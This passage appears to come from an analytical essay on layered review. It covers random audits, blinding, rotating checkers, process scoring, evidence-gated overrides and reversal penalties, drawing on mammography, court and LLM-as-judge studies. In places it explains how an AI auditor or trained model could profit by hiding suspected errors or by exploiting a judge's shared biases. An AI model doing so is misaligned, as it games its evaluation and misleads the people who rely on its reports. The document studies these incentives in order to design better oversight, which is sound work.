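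The rewards in this design depend on the judge's verdict, because nobody observes the truth. Random review therefore makes the auditor accountable for staying silent, but it isn't an independent check. Suppose the auditor is 80% sure that an answer is wrong but sees only a 30% chance that the judge will agree. It gains 1 if the judge's verdict matches its decision and loses 1 if it doesn't. Flagging the answer has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Staying silent has an expected reward of 0.4ρ, where ρ is the chance that an unflagged answer is reviewed. The auditor therefore does better to stay silent about an answer it thinks is probably wrong, and reviewing more unflagged answers increases the expected reward for silence.

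The solver's incentives can go wrong as well. Suppose the auditor's flags and the random draw send the judge 10% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones, and the judge condemns 35% of the wrong answers it sees and 10% of the right ones. A wrong answer then has a 3.5% chance of being punished, and a right one has a 5% chance. Increasing the penalty would strengthen the solver's incentive to answer wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this reversal can happen even when the judge does better than chance.

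Developers can correct for a judge's bias if they know how large it is. They could measure it by planting answers they know to be right or wrong. Suppose they find that the judge catches 35% of errors and marks 10% of right answers as wrong. They could then give a reviewer a reward of 3.4 for matching a verdict of "wrong" and 1 for matching a verdict of "right". The reviewer who is 80% sure that an answer is wrong would have a 30% chance of matching the judge by saying so, for an average reward of 1.02, compared with 0.70 for calling it right. A reviewer who is only 45% sure would average 0.72 for "wrong" and 0.79 for "right". Both now do best by reporting what they believe, even though the judge is as biased as before.

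This works only if the measured rates apply to the case at hand. The judge may catch 35% of errors overall but only 10% of some subtle kind, the same rate at which it condemns right answers. Its verdict then carries no information about whether such an error is present, and a reviewer who recognises the error still earns more by calling the answer right. Planted cases could reveal this, but only if the people who make them think to include that kind of error.

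## Changing how the higher review is done and what reversal costs

Planted cases and random checks change what the lower reviewer is paid for. An organisation can instead leave the scoring alone and change what the higher reviewer sees, who that reviewer is, and which decisions the reviewer may overturn. It can also penalise the lower reviewer less for some reversals than for others.

### Hiding the first verdict

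In blind second judgment, the higher reviewer decides a case before seeing the lower reviewer's verdict. This should prevent the kind of error seen in Recchia and colleagues' study, where participants saw GPT-4's answer first and then grew more confident in it even when it was wrong. Most of the evidence on blinding comes from breast cancer screening, where two people often read each mammogram and AI systems now also give opinions.

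In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for such images. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
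|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had made up the AI system, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging adds that nobody read the mammograms without its suggestions, so we can't tell how well the radiologists would have done alone.

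Taib, Partridge and colleagues made that comparison with a real AI product in *Automation bias in action* (2026). Ten British screening readers judged 60 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers also fixated slightly less often on these images.

However, the rate at which readers correctly cleared the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged rose from 21% to 39%. If they had copied the AI, it would have fallen. Both changes involve calling more mammograms normal, so part of the drop in detection may reflect a general shift in the readers' threshold. This is hard to rule out because everyone used the AI in the second round.

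Experience protects people from an AI's mistakes better in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Very experienced readers called the wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, whether or not they saw the AI's mark. Inexperienced readers did so in 19 readings without the mark and 7 with it.

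AI judges can be just as suggestible. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In some runs, the judge was also told that the text was a revision and that an earlier version had received a failing score, which the researchers had picked at random. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when told this. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average score fell by 0.7 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed.

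In a separate test on company data with human labels, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgments into wrong ones. Neither telling a judge to disregard the earlier score nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the shift in its scores. Removing the earlier verdict is therefore safer than warning the judge about it.

Hiding other information may help less. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer saw a finished piece of work but not the conversation that produced it. The reviewer scored 28.6% for finding errors, with false alarms counted against it, compared with 27.1% for a reviewer that saw the conversation. The difference could be due to chance.

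### What blinding does in real screening programmes

In England, when two readers of a mammogram disagree about whether to recall a woman for further tests, a third reader or a group decides. Only some screening centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices using the records of 1.12 million women. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded to that decision and 33.0% if not. Seeing the first decision prevented about one in seven of these disagreements, so those women's cases didn't go to a third reader or group. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, blinding made almost no difference.

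When the second reader was blinded, 22.1% of the recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% otherwise. The share of all women found to have cancer was about the same. But the researchers didn't assign the centres to either practice, and first readers also recalled fewer women under blinding, which suggests that the centres differed in other ways.

A Dutch study came closer to layered review, because technologists read the mammograms before radiologists did. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Prereading of screening mammograms by technologists may not improve interpretation*, radiologists who couldn't see the technologists' opinions recalled fewer women than those who could (2.1% versus 2.4%) but found just as many cancers. These figures imply about three fewer false alarms per 1,000 women.

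The effect of blinding depends on what happens when readers disagree. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch study of a programme with no third reader, in which blinding raised the share of cancers detected from 76% to 83% but also led to more biopsies of harmless lumps. If every disagreement leads to a referral, readers who judge more independently will refer more women. A third reader can filter those referrals, but someone has to pay for the extra work.

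De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) measured that work in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, a pair of Scottish readers with an agreement of 0.4 sent 36 more cases per 1,000 to the third reader than a pair with 0.8. Second readers there start without seeing the first opinion but may look at it, and they agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. This may have been sensible deference, since pairs that agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers.

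Blinding also deprives reviewers of useful advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 questions that an AI system had passed to people because its confidence was low. Seeing the system's top two answers raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the system had got right. On those it had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. Overall, accuracy rose from about 28% to 38%, a gain that a blind design would have prevented. In a mammography study described in RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, 12 radiologists also detected cancer more accurately with AI support than without.

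A firm can keep most of both benefits by having the checker record a blind verdict, then read the handler's reasons and give a final verdict, explaining any change of mind. The blind verdict records the checker's independent view, and the final one is based on all the available information. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend a blind first pass when clinicians' ratings serve as the standard for an AI judge. They also want auditors to examine a random sample of cases on which everyone agreed, since their agreement may reflect a shared mistake.

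### Why a blind superior can still be predictable

Blinding the superior to the lower reviewer's report does not stop a reviewer who already knows the superior's tastes from catering to them. The original example already assumed a superior who ignored the report, since the 30% chance that the superior would call the answer wrong came from the superior's own error rates.

Under agreement scoring, blinding can even increase the gain from misreporting. Suppose a superior who sees the report adopts it half the time without thinking and judges the answer independently the other half. Reporting "wrong" then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 on average, and reporting "right" scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so a reviewer who believes the answer is wrong gains 0.20 by calling it right. Once the firm blinds the superior, the gain rises to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40, because the superior no longer adopts reports that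 go against their own leanings.

Blinding removes the reward for presentation, because a checker who decides before opening the handler's covering note can't be swayed by its tone or length. Blinding is therefore more useful in an organisation whose lower reviewers polish their reasons than in one whose lower reviewers change their verdicts.

### Rotating the higher reviewer

A handler who doesn't know which checker will read a file can't tailor it to that checker's preferences. As the accountability experiments showed, people who don't know their audience's views have little to shift their own views toward. But the handler may still know what checkers at the firm usually think.

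Suppose the firm has two kinds of checker. Lenient ones, like the superior in the example, catch 35% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones. Strict ones lean equally far the other way, catching 90% of wrong answers and rejecting 65% of right ones. The firm picks a checker at random for each case. The table shows how often two reviewers should expect the checker to call the answer wrong, one who is 80% sure that it is wrong and one who is 80% sure that it is right.

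| Share of lenient checkers | Reviewer who thinks the answer is wrong | Reviewer who thinks the answer is right | Who gains by misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 15% | The first |
| 75% | 44% | 29% | The first |
| 50% | 58% | 43% | Neither |
| 25% | 71% | 56% | The second |
| 0% | 85% | 70% | The second |

Rotation keeps both reviewers honest only if lenient checkers make up about 36% to 64% of the pool. Adding more checkers with the same training and leanings does not help.

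US federal appeals courts rotate reviewers by drawing panels at random, which may explain why trial judges from both parties faced nearly the same risk of reversal in Cohen and Dehejia's data. A circuit dominated by one party resembles the top or bottom of the table.

Developers could rotate AI judges during training, but judges from different companies may favour the same kinds of answers. In the paediatric tests that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, panels of models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did. A model trained against such a panel could still learn to exploit any mistakes its members share.

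Rotation also makes scores noisier. With an even mix of the two kinds of checker, a reviewer who was always right would match the checker 62.5% of the time, and one who flipped a coin would match 50%. Over 100 cases, luck typically moves a reviewer's match rate by about five points, so the firm would need several hundred cases to rank reviewers who were closer in ability than these two. Customers would also notice that similar claims got different outcomes depending on who checked them.

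### Grading the reasoning instead of the result

Process accountability means judging people on how they reach a decision, and outcome accountability means judging them on how it turns out. Many psychologists have favoured process accountability, because pressure to get results can make people anxious and defensive. Process accountability also seems fairer to a reviewer who reasons well and has bad luck.

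In a ten-month forecasting tournament, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 people to be scored on accuracy, on process or on an equal mix of the two. Everyone received the same training in good forecasting. Half of the process score depended on activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they included and how many news stories they opened. The other half came from ratings by other forecasters. About 11 of them rated how useful and well reasoned each written explanation was.

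The table shows the accuracy of each group's average forecast as a Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% on every two-way question scores 0.5. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every two-way question to get the same score.

| What the score rewarded | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
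|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |

The gap between process and accuracy grew during the tournament. Chang and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that people judged on process keep to standard practice when circumstances change. Conforming also protects them, because they can say they followed the approved method when the result is bad. This is a form of review-proofing in which people try to match the manual instead of the superior's opinion.

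The one clear advantage of process scoring was that forecasters wrote explanations that did more to improve other people's forecasts. An organisation that wants its reviewers to teach one another might accept slightly less accurate verdicts, or use the mixed score.

Scoring people on activity also encourages padding. In earlier years of the tournament, people who added more links had been more accurate, but nobody had rewarded them for links. Once links earn points, people can raise their scores by linking to pages they haven't read. Chang and colleagues made padding harder by telling forecasters roughly how the scoring worked but keeping the exact measures secret. They also tested just one version of process accountability, and better guidelines might have worked better.

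Laboratory results are mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgments from several clues. Process accountability improved their judgments when each clue counted separately, but not in more complex tasks. Later, researchers in Germany had 144 people learn to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as their legs and spots. Some had to explain their estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. Having to explain made them neither more nor less accurate, and a second experiment with a simpler task also found no benefit.

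In the tournament, the raters saw each explanation without the forecaster's name or probability, so they couldn't simply reward forecasts that matched their own. The same method would be useful in layered review, where a quality checker could grade a claims handler's reasoning with the verdict removed. But the reasoning will often reveal the verdict, and a checker who dislikes a conclusion can usually find fault with the argument for it.

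### Letting a reviewer overrule only with proof

A higher reviewer with unlimited power to overrule can make good decisions worse as well as correct bad ones. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested an "evidence gate", a rule that lets the reviewer change a decision only after proving a specific violation.

In Ali's main task, one AI agent proposes one of seven policies. It should choose the policy that is best for everyone overall among those that satisfy a limit protecting a particular person. A reviewer model then sees the same information and the proposal, and recommends a policy. Under broad override, that recommendation becomes final if a program can read it. Under the evidence gate, the reviewer must also fill in a record showing that the proposal breaks the limit and that the replacement does not. The program compares the record with the task data and keeps the original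 proposal if anything is wrong.

Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so the only difference was whether a recommendation took effect. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the best option won under the gate than under broad override. The second task was to choose a set of public projects within a budget while covering enough people from a protected group. Each figure comes from 96 cases with proposals Ali had planted.

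| Task and reviewer | Proposal was already the best | Proposal broke a limit | Proposal kept the limits but wasn't the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Policies, Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Projects, Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Projects, Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0 | −87.5 |

With broad override, each reviewer replaced 85 of the 96 best policies with something worse. The gate stopped all of these changes, because it let a reviewer change a proposal only by showing that it broke a limit, and the best policies broke none. For the same reason, it blocked every improvement, however large, to a proposal that kept the limits but wasn't the best. These gains and losses follow from the rule, so the experiment adds only a measurement of their size.

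Which rule is better depends on what the reviewer usually receives. If π_C, π_V and π_U are the shares of proposals that are correct, in violation, and compliant but not the best, and each δ is the matching figure from the table, the gate's overall effect is

Δ = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U

If we ignore violations, the gate does better on the policy task when more than 2.3% of proposals are already the best, with Qwen as the reviewer. With Mistral, the threshold is 6.6%. On the project task, the thresholds are 46% with Qwen and 68% with Mistral. An organisation with excellent lower reviewers should therefore restrict the higher reviewer more.

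When the models wrote their own policy proposals, only 8 of 96 were the best for Qwen and 4 for Mistral. Broad review by Qwen fixed two proposals and spoiled seven, while the gate fixed one and spoiled none. Broad review by Mistral fixed six and spoiled four, and the gate changed none of these results.

A gentler remedy is to tell the reviewer that it may leave a proposal alone. Ali tried this by letting the reviewer retain, replace or escalate each proposal. Qwen then kept all 48 of the best proposals but also let 19 of 48 violations through. Mistral replaced all 48 of the best proposals anyway. Neither model escalated a case. Asking for a fuller record didn't reliably help either, and 38 of Mistral's 288 longer records were unusable.

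Both models are small, and every task had a table of figures that a program could check. A program could also check a budget or a filing deadline, but not whether water damage is recent. The gate also enforces whatever limit its designers wrote down, including a bad one.

Ali's proposing agents did not adapt to the reviewer, so the experiment doesn't test review-proofing, but the rule should weaken it. If a checker can overturn a claims handler's refusals only by citing a breached clause, the handler has no reason to guess how the checker feels about that type of claim. The risk is that the checker also can't correct errors that don't breach a clause. Trial judges have similar protection for their findings of fact, and some appear to use it to follow their own politics.

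### Making honest disagreement cheaper

A reversal hurts the lower reviewer in the same way whether it corrects a careless mistake or settles a point on which sensible people disagree. An organisation could keep the penalty for careless mistakes and reduce it for reasonable disagreements, as Chinese courts now do when they attribute a reversal to "differing understandings".

An example with invented numbers shows why one penalty for reversal can't encourage both honesty and effort. On a contestable claim, a handler values giving an honest verdict at 2 units of pay. The checker would overturn the honest verdict 50% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. The handler will be honest if the extra 40 percentage points of risk cost less than 2 units, so the penalty must be below 5. On a routine claim, careful reading takes effort worth 1 unit and lowers the chance of reversal from 15% to 5%.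 The handler will make that effort only if the penalty is above 10.

Raising the penalty from 4 to 12 makes the firm's reviewers work carefully on easy claims, but it also leads them to give safe verdicts instead of candid ones on hard claims. Hübert's model has the same tension, since a judge who minds reversals less is less biased but also works less. Berlemann and Christmann's findings on German judges suggest that the loss of deterrence is real.

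Separate penalties solve the problem if the firm can tell the two kinds of reversal apart. Suppose it sets a penalty of 15 for carelessness and none for honest disagreement, but sometimes mistakes one for the other.

| Careless mistakes that the firm punishes | Honest disagreements that it punishes by mistake | Expected penalty for a careless reversal | Expected penalty for an honest one | Result |
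|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 15 | 0 | Careful and candid |
| 70% | 20% | 10.5 | 3 | Careful and candid |
| 70% | 40% | 10.5 | 6 | Careful but not candid |
| 50% | 20% | 7.5 | 3 | Candid but careless |

Raising the penalty can make the last row work, but not the third. At a penalty of 22, the expected penalties in the last row would be 11 and 4.4. In this example, a penalty can work only if the firm punishes careless mistakes more than twice as often as honest disagreements.

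Some questions are easy to sort by whether they have a definite answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues separate whether a medical note kept an emergency instruction, which does, from whether the note is complete enough, on which clinicians may reasonably differ. A reversal on the first kind of question suggests a mistake, but a reversal on the second may only show that the checker has different standards.

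For less obvious cases, a firm could give the file to several checkers who can't see one another's verdicts, and waive the penalty if they disagree. This costs more, and in some fields it would waive nearly every penalty. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. Checkers may also disagree because one of them was careless. Or they may agree because they share a bias, and the firm would then punish the one handler who had noticed the problem.

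Whoever sorts the reversals becomes another reviewer to please. A handler who expects leniency for "honest disagreement" has a reason to make every file look like a close call, for instance by listing arguments on both sides of an easy claim. This would be harder if the firm asked handlers to record how sure they were before the check, then tested some of those claims independently. A handler who had called hundreds of claims close but turned out to be right about nearly all of them would have to explain why they had seemed so uncertain.
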